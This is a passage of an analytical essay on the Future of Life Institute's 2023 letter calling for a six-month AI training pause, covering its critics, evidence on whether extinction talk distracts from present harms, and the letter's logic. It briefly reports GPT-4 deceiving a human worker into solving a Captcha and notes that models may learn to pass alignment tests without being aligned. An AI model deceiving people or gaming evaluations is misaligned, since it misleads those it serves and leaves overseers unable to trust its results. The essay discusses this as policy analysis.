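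Kapoor and Narayanan also disliked the proposed pause. In AI Snake Oil, they accused FLI of a "containment mindset" suited to nuclear weapons and human cloning, although the letter mentions only cloning of the two. Language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and the know-how was already widespread. A 4-gigabyte version of Meta's model LLaMA ran on a 2020 laptop and was in the same class as GPT-3. Kapoor and Narayanan expected new risks to come mainly from the thousands of apps companies were building around existing models, so they preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules that differed by use. The laptop example is weak evidence against FLI's proposal, which would have stopped only training runs beyond GPT-4. The point about apps is stronger, and resembles Altman's complaint that FLI had left out products built on GPT-4.

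Narayanan told the magazine Motherboard that FLI's questions about jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control were "nonsense" and "ridiculous", according to Techdirt. That is a cruder objection than the one he published with Kapoor, which at least credited FLI with choosing the right topics.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, also thought the letter missed some major concerns: that Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market, that many creative workers might lose their jobs, and that companies were exaggerating what their products could do. She said the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She was right that the letter doesn't mention exaggerated marketing. But its question about "fulfilling" jobs presumably includes creative ones,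 and FLI did ask for new regulators, audits and liability for harm.

### A protest from authors whom FLI had cited

The first work in FLI's first footnote is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever-larger language models. Four of its authors attacked the letter on 31 March. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI systems, and listed three:

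- Companies exploit workers and take huge amounts of data to create products that profit a few.
- Synthetic media is spreading rapidly, which reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the information people rely on.
- Power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

"None" is too strong, because watermarking is a partial remedy for synthetic media, and they had just praised FLI for requesting it. They also quoted and agreed with FLI's line about unelected tech leaders, but added that academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money should not make the decisions either. FLI's letter therefore touches on two of the three harms but doesn't mention the exploitation of workers and data.

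The critics disagreed about which harms were already real. Gebru and colleagues counted the spread of synthetic media as an ongoing harm, while Kapoor and Narayanan called a flood of machine-made propaganda speculative. The two harms differ slightly, since a synthetic picture can repeat a stereotype without being part of a propaganda campaign. But FLI's first question could be about either, so whether it describes a present or futuristic harm depends partly on which critic is reading it.

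Gebru and colleagues had a stronger case when they criticized how the letter places harm in time. FLI treats harms as possible, coming or still up for decision, and never mentions anyone who has already lost money, work or freedom because of an AI system. A footnote lists eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects", but Gebru and colleagues pointed out that eugenics is a real practice that has been doing harm since the 19th century. The wording may only reflect how quickly FLI wrote the letter, but it shows the same tendency to overlook harm that has already happened.

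They also wanted the people affected to have a say, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear particular clothes, traumatised content moderators, artists and gig workers. FLI wanted companies to work with policymakers and independent experts but mentioned no affected group.

Gebru and colleagues objected that FLI's talk of society "adapting" treated the future of technology as fixed. This is only half fair. FLI called for a pause, so it must have thought people could choose, but the choice it offered was largely about speed. Gebru and colleagues wanted regulation to shape what companies built, starting with a duty to disclose training data and model designs.

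Their most serious charge was that the letter reflected longtermism, which they called a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. The text gives this little support. FLI does not mention future generations or argue that the far future should outweigh the present. Losing control of civilization would be terrible for people alive now, so someone could fear it without being a longtermist. Bengio signed while rejecting much of what longtermists had written. The charge is about FLI as an organisation. Longtermism may explain why FLI cared about advanced AI, but it is not a step in the letter's argument.

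### The Reuters report

On the same day, Reuters reported that four experts whose work FLI had cited were unhappy with the letter. Three of them, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had co-written the Stochastic Parrots paper. The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had written with Bucknall about present-day AI as an existential risk factor. These were two of the twelve works in the footnote. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote another, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider unlikely events that would be devastating.

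Mitchell objected that FLI had treated "questionable ideas as a given" and set priorities that benefited its own supporters. She said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Dori-Hacohen accepted a link between AI and existential risk but rejected FLI's emphasis on more powerful machines. She had argued that existing AI could affect people's decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a letter about propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter after he bought it.

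Tegmark replied that by citing someone, FLI claimed their support only for one sentence, not the whole letter. That is a reasonable rule, but FLI's citations don't meet it. The sentence is about the risks of AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence". Gebru and colleagues considered such intelligence imaginary, and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI could be dangerous without it. Their papers are evidence that AI poses serious risks, but not that those risks come from the kind of system FLI describes.

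Kapoor and Narayanan recommended the Stochastic Parrots paper to their readers, along with Laura Weidinger and colleagues' overview of the risks of language models. FLI cites both, so it clearly knew about the research on present harms, but it used that research to support a general claim about risk and left out most of the specific harms.

### Do FLI's replies change what the letter rested on?

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), also published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It acknowledged several harms missing from the letter, including discrimination, and called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive". It added that it had supported the American government's framework for managing AI risks, a regulator's action against misleading claims about AI, and European rules on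 liability.

FLI's record of supporting such rules is decent evidence that it cared about present harms, since a record is harder to invent than a sentence of concern. But it does not change what the letter rested on. More than a thousand people had signed before the FAQ existed, and FLI did not add the missing harms to the text. The FAQ makes their absence more noticeable, because it shows that FLI could produce a good list of them within days. FLI had also backed other measures against discrimination, so it may have cared about that harm and still seen the training pause as a remedy for something else.

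The FAQ has a more useful answer for people who thought artificial general intelligence was hype. In it, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that AI systems were growing more powerful anyway, that malicious people could exploit them, and that ordinary consumers might be misled or worse. One of its examples was a test in which GPT-4 tricked a human worker into completing a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. This case for caution does not depend on superintelligence, but FLI spelled it out only after critics had accused it of hype.

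Tegmark answered the charge of distraction in his TIME essay that April by comparing it to refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because that would distract people from climate change. The comparison works if an asteroid is coming, but many critics disputed that. He supported work on both kinds of risk, but the critics' complaint was about priorities, and he largely proved them right by ranking extinction above everything else. Silva (2026) reports in *Whose Safety?* that he gave a similar answer when Democracy Now! raised present dangers such as biometric surveillance. FLI did not rank extinction above everything else in the letter.

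Two volunteers who helped write the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement offered a better reply in TIME that summer. They argued that present harms and future risks "share a common core", and that setting them against each other made the root causes harder to address. Their argument fits the case of a hijacked AI assistant, but neither it nor Struckman and Kupiec's similar claim about a single source fits the case of underpaid workers.

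### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emily Bender was still making the charge of distraction in May 2026, though by then against AI companies' marketing. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies tell people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and exploited labour. The charge is about the effects of such warnings, so whether it is true affects how much harm the letter could have done by emphasising the future, but cannot settle what FLI's reasons were.

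Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening text, about existential threats from AI. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

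The existential headlines made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing catastrophe on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. The one result that supported the critics came from the second experiment, where people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

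These experiments are strong evidence against a simple version of the charge, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or jobs. They are weaker evidence about politicians, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money. Participants could rate every risk highly without having to choose among them, but a legislator who spends a month on one bill can't spend it on another. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

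Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at institutions in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They broke the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They found the argument largely unsupported. ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the rush of investment, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed others on deepfakes. They conceded that some trade-offs exist, since cleaning biased data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their paper deserves less weight than the experiments because Risto Uuk works for FLI and much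 of the evidence is chosen examples. But the examples show that governments could still act on present harms after the letter.

News coverage supports the same conclusion. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from English-language news in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of their six categories, societal risks were the most common and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term risks after ChatGPT's release. Existential risk clearly did not take over the news, though neither result shows what newspapers would have printed if nobody had talked about extinction.

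Warning of extinction may not be a very effective way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argued that these warnings had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rose more when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Experts separate catastrophe from present harm less neatly than the argument over the letter suggested. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts judged the five most severe to be dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Even with practical safeguards, they gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic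 outcome. "Catastrophic" could mean as little as $100 billion in losses, so this is far from a forecast of extinction. But it shows that catastrophe and present harm overlap, because familiar harms can become catastrophic as they grow.

The critics' best evidence comes from academic research. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, most sharply between 2023 and 2024, and overtook papers on AI ethics. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, but because the conferences grew, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Researchers therefore kept studying present harms, though safety gained far more of the new attention. About 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78 per cent of the ethics papers, partly because Silva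 counted most work on social bias as ethics.

But the growing field was not mainly about catastrophe either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers focused on controlling or detecting scheming systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three quarters were about understanding how models work inside, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. If this work drew researchers away from present harms, it drew them mostly to the technical problem of control rather than to predictions of extinction.

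## Would the case for a training pause stand without unsolved alignment?

The letter's argument could be better or worse than its signers' motives. One way to test how far it depends on alignment difficulty is to set out its steps, remove one kind of worry at a time, and see whether the rest still supports a stop on training. Without alignment difficulty, there is still some case for slowing down, but it supports limits on the use of AI at least as well as limits on training. If alignment difficulty is the only worry, a limit on training makes more sense, but six months looks far too short.

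### The argument in five steps

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not number the claims in its letter or explain exactly how they fit together, but the argument seems to be this:

1. Laboratories will soon train systems more powerful than GPT-4.
2. Nobody can understand, predict or reliably control such systems.
3. Developers should build powerful systems only when there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.
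4. The race prevents any laboratory from taking the time to gain that confidence.
5. Therefore, all laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the first four claims, which support waiting until somebody has good reason for confidence, whether that takes a month or thirty years. FLI instead asked for a minimum period and assumed that laboratories and governments would use it to gain some of that confidence. If laboratories spent six months collecting data for their next models, they would end the pause knowing little more about how to control them.

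There could be reasons other than lack of control to doubt that a system's effects would be positive. A government might have that doubt even if it trusted the system to obey its operators. Someone who was not worried about alignment could therefore replace the claim about control with the claim that nobody knows whether society could cope with more powerful systems, even obedient ones. The argument would have the same form, but the new claim is less clearly a reason to stop training in particular.

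### If every system did what its operator wanted

If developers in March 2023 had known how to make any system do exactly what its operator wanted, some harms would have shrunk at once. Chatbots would have stopped inventing facts for people who wanted accurate answers, and a company could have made its chatbot refuse every fraudster it recognised. Much of the remaining misuse would have come from careless companies and from people running models on their own computers, with no company in between.

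Solving alignment would have left other harms as bad or made them worse. Employers would have had more reason to replace staff with software that always followed instructions. Anyone trying to seize power would have had systems that never refused orders, an advantage over past dictators, whose soldiers and officials sometimes did.

A training pause would not have affected models already in use. A propagandist could have kept using GPT-4 for all six months, and a company could have continued with plans to replace its call centre. The pause would have prevented only the extra harm from a more powerful model.

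Even if alignment had been solved, a pause could have given legislators time to write rules for GPT-4 without worrying that a stronger model would make them obsolete before they took effect. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He lists the risks as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". If researchers solved control, the other two risks would remain and prevention could still lag behind.

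But Amodei is asking for a slower pace, while FLI asked for a single pause. Laboratories could have kept improving their methods during the pause, so the first model afterwards might have been a bigger jump than the one postponed, and society would have had to adapt to it all at once. Most of the disruption during those six months would probably have come from companies finding uses for existing models, which a limit on training would not have slowed.

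Limits on deployment fit these harms better. Alexis Hunt argued for them in a comment on *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, a blog post about the letter by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Hunt imagined an engineer who lets an AI check the plans for a building, which then collapses. The main fault is the engineer's neglect of a legal duty, so lawmakers should enforce that duty instead of restricting the size of the model. For hiring, Hunt wanted governments to set and enforce a high standard of fairness, which would soon give companies that sell hiring software a strong interest in alignment.

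This argument is persuasive for buildings and job applications, where a regulator can identify who is responsible. It works less well once people have their own copies of a model. Another commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that Meta's LLaMA had leaked and people were already experimenting with powerful models on ordinary computers. No rule about products could have recalled those copies. Very few laboratories could train anything beyond GPT-4, so a government could have monitored them more easily than it could monitor everyone who used their models.

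Limits on deployment are also poorly suited to preventing concentration of power, because a company can gain power from a system without releasing it. It could keep an obedient model to itself and use it to outdo its competitors or influence a government. A ban on release might even increase its advantage by keeping the model from everyone else. So even if alignment were solved, limiting training would address this harm better than limiting deployment. But a six-month pause would have done little more than postpone the problem. FLI argued in its FAQ that the pause was too short for other countries to catch up, and companies well behind the leaders would have struggled to catch up too.

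If alignment were solved, the strongest reasons to pause training would be leaked models and concentrated power. Propaganda and job loss, the two broader harms that FLI names most clearly in the letter, would be weak reasons.

### If control were the only problem

Now suppose that nobody would misuse AI, that people who lost their jobs would live well, and that no company would become too powerful, but that developers still could not control their systems. The GPT-4 threshold makes much more sense on these assumptions, because the worry is about a system that does not exist yet and whose abilities its makers cannot predict. A rule about release would come too late if the system could do serious damage during training or testing, as Jaan Tallinn feared. People had used GPT-4 for two weeks without a disaster, which was little reassurance, but nobody had even that much experience with its successor.

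Alignment difficulty supports a limit on training only if the next model might do serious harm before its release, or if nobody could withdraw it afterwards. FLI did not argue for either claim in the letter. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is out of its makers' control in a small way, but a laboratory can train it without hurting anyone if it keeps patients from using it. The remedy is proper testing before release, which is roughly what Andrew Barto and Alan Winfield wanted.

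Aaronson doubted the more extreme version. He wrote that the story from a GPT-5 training run to the death of everyone on Earth had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill in, and that he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from various natural stupidities. Later experience gives his view some support. METR, which evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. Those models were far more capable than GPT-4, so the next step after GPT-4 was probably less dangerous than Tallinn feared, though nobody could have known this in March 2023.

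FLI's idea of setting the threshold by the computation in a training run has a practical advantage, because a laboratory can estimate that figure before training starts but can measure a model's abilities only afterwards. However, OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4. Computation is also a good guide to a system's power only while methods stay roughly the same, because better algorithms can produce a more powerful model from the same computation.

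In his TIME article, Yudkowsky wanted a ceiling on training computation that would move down over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. Those efficiency gains would hardly have mattered in six months, when FLI could have kept one fixed limit, but they would matter a lot in a pause that lasted until researchers had solved alignment.

Setting a ceiling on training does not establish where the danger starts. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) warned that the important thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross "critical lines without noticing". A milder version of this may have happened since. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. This uncertainty is a reason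 to stop well before the suspected danger, but it also means that FLI could not show that GPT-4 was the right place to stop.

### Why not pause every new technology?

Aaronson published his post in the week of the letter. He was working that year on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, the company with the most to lose, though he said he was answering only for himself. He did not think extreme caution was absurd, and wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to change his mind about a pause. But first he had four questions for the signatories. Would their reasoning have applied to almost any new technology? Why should the pause last six months? How would anyone know when it was safe to resume? And how could people who had ridiculed GPT as unimpressive now call it an existential danger?

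He thought that people who agreed with Yudkowsky, whom he called the "Orthodox", could easily answer all four. He did not share their view, but he found it consistent. He was confused by the signatories who played down both GPT's abilities and the predictions of an AI apocalypse.

As Aaronson presents it, the Orthodox case for treating AI differently from other new technologies is that, unlike anything else people have made, it could become to us "as we are to orangutans". A signatory worried about propaganda would find it harder to explain the difference. Aaronson wrote that he would be less confused if such people openly argued for pausing the improvement of printing presses to avert Europe's religious wars, or of radio transmitters to prevent the rise of Hitler. They would also have to say that they trusted governments to foresee the harms and manage the pauses.

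Supporters of the pause would probably do best to reply that AI is moving faster than printing did. Printing spread across Europe over decades, while OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within four months of each other. They could add that FLI was asking for very little, since the equivalent for printing would have been six months without faster presses while existing presses kept running. That comparison makes the request sound less extreme, but it also makes it hard to believe that such a pause would have prevented a war.

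Hunt, who answered Aaronson's questions as a policymaker would, accepted that the reasoning applied to any technology. Hunt thought governments should prepare for problems they knew they did not understand, such as how copyright applies to AI, but could not be expected to wait for dangers nobody had thought of. Hunt also saw a case for pausing development in the meantime, despite thinking that model size was the wrong thing to regulate. This position is reasonable, but it makes the training pause more a way to put pressure on governments than to prevent any particular harm.

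Aaronson's question about people who had mocked GPT is partly about hypocrisy, but it contains a better argument. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, a smarter GPT-5 should be safer, and developers should train it as fast as they can. The Orthodox avoid this problem because they fear GPT-4 for the opposite reason: they think it is extremely impressive.

A system does not have to be clever to do harm. A fraudster only needs passable text, and an employer may replace staff with software that does the job slightly worse but much more cheaply. Gary Marcus had a similar worry about "Mediocre AI". A smarter model is not always safer, because people check a system less carefully when it is usually right and so may miss the remaining mistakes.

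This answer shows that GPT could be both weak and dangerous, but it gives little support for a pause on training. If the problem is that companies trust unreliable systems too much, they should trust them less, and a more accurate model might help. Marcus's proposed ban on wide deployment followed from his worry much more directly than FLI's training pause did.

### Why six months, and when to resume?

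Aaronson answers that if alignment is the problem, six months is "very far from sufficient" but better than no pause. Yudkowsky similarly called the proposal "an improvement on the margin" and said he respected everyone who had signed the letter, but he did not sign because it asked for too little. He thought alignment might take thirty years, sixty times as long as the pause. Nate Soares held a similar view but signed, so even people who agreed about alignment could disagree about whether to support a small step.

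Aaronson was confused by the letter's choice of six months until a friend who had signed it explained his reasons. The friend, an academic AI researcher, had long been sceptical of predictions of doom. He and his colleagues had started writing papers about ChatGPT's safety problems, but OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later and made the work obsolete. They were now writing about GPT-4, and he wondered whether GPT-5 would make them discard that work too. Aaronson joked that six months was long enough to get papers into academic conferences, even if it might not save civilisation.

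If outside researchers need longer to study a model than a company needs to replace it, their findings will always be about the previous model. This is a good reason for a delay of months, not decades, and it applies to studies of bias or misinformation as well as to studies of control. But the same problem would recur with the next model, so the argument supports longer gaps between all new models more than a single pause.

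A signatory worried about jobs or misuse would want the pause to last as long as it takes to make new rules. Hunt suggested 18 months, because a government would need time to work out a sensible response but might never finish without a deadline. Hunt thought that if the deadline was too short, governments would miss it, extend it, and perhaps keep extending it. Hunt also joked that Europe would pass something excellent "sometime in around 2038", and doubted that the American government could produce such rules at all.

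The Future of Life Institute more or less conceded that six months was too short, since it expected the governance work to take longer and hoped to build political will for it. As evidence that political will was already building, it said UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, had used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics. This is weak evidence, because urging governments to act is much easier than getting them to pass laws.

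FLI's better argument was that the pause would help the companies coordinate. A few companies could plausibly start developing shared safety procedures in six months. This argument applies to any kind of harm, though it is easier to imagine companies agreeing on how to control a model than on how to protect jobs, because protecting jobs depends more on governments and employers.

FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different sources. Scientists had halted some experiments because they might be hazardous, and at the conference they and government experts banned some experiments and wrote rules for doing others safely. FLI credited this with huge progress in biotechnology afterwards. The comparison supports the idea that researchers can stop and agree on rules. But the scientists were worried about hazardous experiments,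 so their case is a closer match for systems that nobody can control than for propaganda or unemployment. They also resumed because they had rules to follow, not because a fixed number of months had passed.

Aaronson's hardest question for FLI is when training could resume. His answer for the Orthodox is that developers should resume only when they understand their systems well enough to "mathematically explain why they won't do anything bad". That condition is clear, but a laboratory might never meet it. Hunt's condition was a legal framework that covered the known gaps. Governments could meet Hunt's condition without any progress on alignment, so it would be a poor reason to resume if the main danger was a system that nobody could stop.

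FLI's letter contains both a minimum period and a general rule about confidence, and it is unclear what should happen if six months pass and nobody is confident. People at least cannot argue about whether a date has arrived. Henry Kautz, who also commented on Aaronson's post, said it was wishful thinking to expect a government moratorium to end after six months, and predicted years of lost funding for AI research in America and Europe.

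In its 2025 statement on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute set conditions for lifting its proposed ban rather than a date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Apart from the institute's condition of public support, both demands fit a worry about control better than the 2023 letter's fixed six months does.

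### What would "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" mean?

FLI wanted the protocols written during the pause to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use this standard of proof because convicting an innocent person is supposed to be much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Applied to AI, it implies that releasing a dangerous system is much worse than delaying a safe one. That is sensible if the mistake could be irreversible, as losing control of a very powerful system might be, but less so if people can notice and correct it, as with errors in a chatbot's financial advice.

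No useful language model could meet this standard for every kind of misuse. A model that can write a moving appeal for a charity can write one for a fraudster, and it often has no way to distinguish between them. The standard is even less suitable for job loss, because a system that threatened no one's job would be of very little use to employers. If "safe" covered all the broader harms, the standard would amount to a permanent ban on more powerful systems. The OECD wording in FLI's footnote, which rules out only "unreasonable" risk, suits these harms better because a regulator can weigh them against the benefits.

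The stricter standard is more plausible for control, because a developer could in principle have very good evidence that a system would not resist correction. But there was no accepted way to get such evidence in 2023, and there still isn't. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

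The companies' claims are also much weaker than FLI's standard. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. If they did, the company thought it only "somewhat likely" that it could mitigate catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Even well-founded confidence in existing models would be a poor reason to end a pause on training, because models' capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", as Anthropic acknowledged in listing the limitations of its assessment.

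## Did differing motives shape what the letter asked for?

Differing motives probably shaped the letter's accompanying measures more than the training pause. FLI had finished the text before most signatories saw it, so those signatories' worries could have affected its demands only if the drafters anticipated them or heard them from the few people FLI consulted. No drafter has described doing either. The best evidence that differing motives shaped the measures is that a couple of them would do almost nothing about a system that nobody could control.

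### How signatories' worries could have reached the text

Struckman and Kupiec call the early signatories "unconsulted" and write that FLI approached them weeks before publication. If Jaan Tallinn's account of the drafting is right, FLI approached them closer to one week before. Either way, FLI offered them a text to accept or refuse.

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the nonprofit heads could presumably suggest changes, but FLI has not said what they suggested. The two known differences between drafts are a deleted claim about GPT-5 and the argument over the six months, and neither concerns which harms to include. Some of the letter's phrases match the views of people FLI consulted. For example, the letter asks for institutions to cope with disruptions "especially to democracy", and democracy was Bengio's main worry that spring. But the worry was common, and FLI's staff could easily have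 written the phrase without him.

The nonprofit heads who signed the letter could have influenced its text in several ways. They included Nate Soares of MIRI, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. In the same week as the letter, Rotenberg's organisation asked an American regulator to stop new GPT releases, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mentioned in its FAQ. It is unclear whether FLI consulted any of the three. If it did consult Rotenberg, he didn't get a halt on releases into the letter.

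The drafters could also have adjusted the text to suit a wide audience without consulting anyone. FLI needed many signatures, but no drafter has said that FLI added a particular measure to win them. A single drafter with several worries could have written the same list.

### What each measure was for

Besides the pause, the Future of Life Institute made nine requests in the letter. The table shows what each could do about systems that developers cannot control, and about broader harms from systems they can control.

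| Measure | Use against systems nobody can control | Use against broader harms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety protocols, with outside audits | Tests for unexpected or disobedient behaviour | Tests for misuse |
| Research to improve existing systems | Makes them easier to understand and correct | Makes them more accurate |
| New regulators | Could restrict dangerous training runs | Could restrict harmful products |
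| Tracking of powerful systems and computing power | Shows who is training what, and whether they have paused | Shows who is gaining power, but does little for jobs |
| Watermarking and provenance | Almost none | Helps people recognise fakes and trace leaked models |
| Auditing and certification | Helps if auditors have tests that work | Can find bias and weak safeguards |
| Liability for harm | Encourages care, but is useless after an irreversible disaster | Compensates victims, though probably not people who lose jobs lawfully |
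| Public money for technical safety research | This is its main purpose | Helps indirectly, for example against hijacked assistants |
| Institutions for economic and political disruption | Almost none | This is its main purpose |

Someone who feared only loss of control would have had little reason to ask for institutions to handle economic disruption or for watermarks, which can identify synthetic images but can't keep a system under control. Someone who cared only about jobs and propaganda would have been unlikely to make technical safety research a priority for public funding. These three requests are the clearest sign in the letter's demands that more than one concern motivated it.

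The other six could address several worries, partly because FLI described them loosely. For example, FLI did not say whether it wanted a regulator to focus on giant training runs or on biased hiring software. Signatories who disagreed about the danger could therefore support the same wording while expecting different things from it.

However, the broader worries did not change the letter's central demand for a pause in training. FLI did not ask any company to withdraw a product or delay a release, although limits on deployment would have suited Marcus, Andrew Barto and many of the interviewees much better than a limit on training. FLI addressed the broader harms by adding other measures alongside the pause.

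### What FLI recommended when it needed no signatures

Three weeks after the date on the letter, FLI published a policy brief for governments, which nobody outside FLI had to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) has seven recommendations:

1. Require outside auditing and certification of certain AI systems.
2. Regulate access to large amounts of computing power.
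3. Set up capable national AI agencies.
4. Make companies liable for harm their AI causes.
5. Prevent and track leaks of AI models.
6. Spend more public money on technical safety research.
7. Develop standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content and recommendations.

The letter also listed seven governance measures, but they differ from FLI's seven. FLI split the letter's request for watermarking and provenance into one recommendation on leaked models and another on content. It dropped the request for institutions to deal with economic and political disruption, so its remedies no longer covered job loss. FLI warned in its introduction that AI systems "could destabilize labor markets and political institutions", but it recommended no retraining, income support or protection for employees. Its closest recommendation was that AI agencies publish lessons from their assessments,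 so that workers and others would know what problems to look out for.

This omission does not show that FLI mentioned jobs in the letter only to attract people. FLI called the recommendations "by no means exhaustive" and said they mostly reflected a consensus among AI policy experts, who may have had little to say about unemployment insurance. Governments also tend to handle employment through different departments. But FLI evidently had a plan for technical research and none for jobs. It wanted at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratories to go to technical safety projects. It also complained that perhaps 100 people worldwide worked full time on making AI safe and aligned, while private investment in AI reached nearly $100 billion in 2022.

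Other broader harms became more prominent in the brief than in the letter. FLI mentioned credit scoring that discriminates against ethnic groups, and wanted agencies to record incidents such as a facial recognition system causing an innocent person's arrest. It also explained more fully what it meant by "loyal", one of the eight adjectives in the letter. A disloyal system might steer its user towards a particular airline, or towards a diagnosis treated with more profitable drugs, because its developer gains from this. Such a system is doing what its developer wants. In the letter, "loyal" could be read as "obedient", but in the brief it is mainly about companies exploiting their customers.

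Some recommendations addressed both kinds of worry. FLI wanted auditors to check powerful systems for possible use as weapons and for unethical behaviour, and cited a benchmark that measures whether AI agents seek power. It also wanted developers to complete a risk assessment before they could use large amounts of specialised computing power, and it wanted chips that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. These last two measures especially suit a worry about control, because they would apply before a system existed.

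The brief is imperfect evidence of what FLI would have written in March without a coalition to please. Critics had spent the previous two weeks complaining that the letter ignored discrimination, which may be why FLI included it in the brief. The brief also opens with quotations from Peter Stone, Emad Mostaque, Marcus, Russell and Bengio, so FLI still had its signatories in mind.

### One reason and no demand

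In a statement released by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, the signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no other reason and did not ask for a pause, a law or any other specific measure. The Center said it wanted to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks and create common knowledge that many experts took them seriously. Tallinn had said something similar about the pause letter.

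More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the day of its release, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They included the heads of three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and three signatories of the pause letter, Bengio, Russell and Mostaque. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, two of the pause letter's most famous signatories, had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed either.

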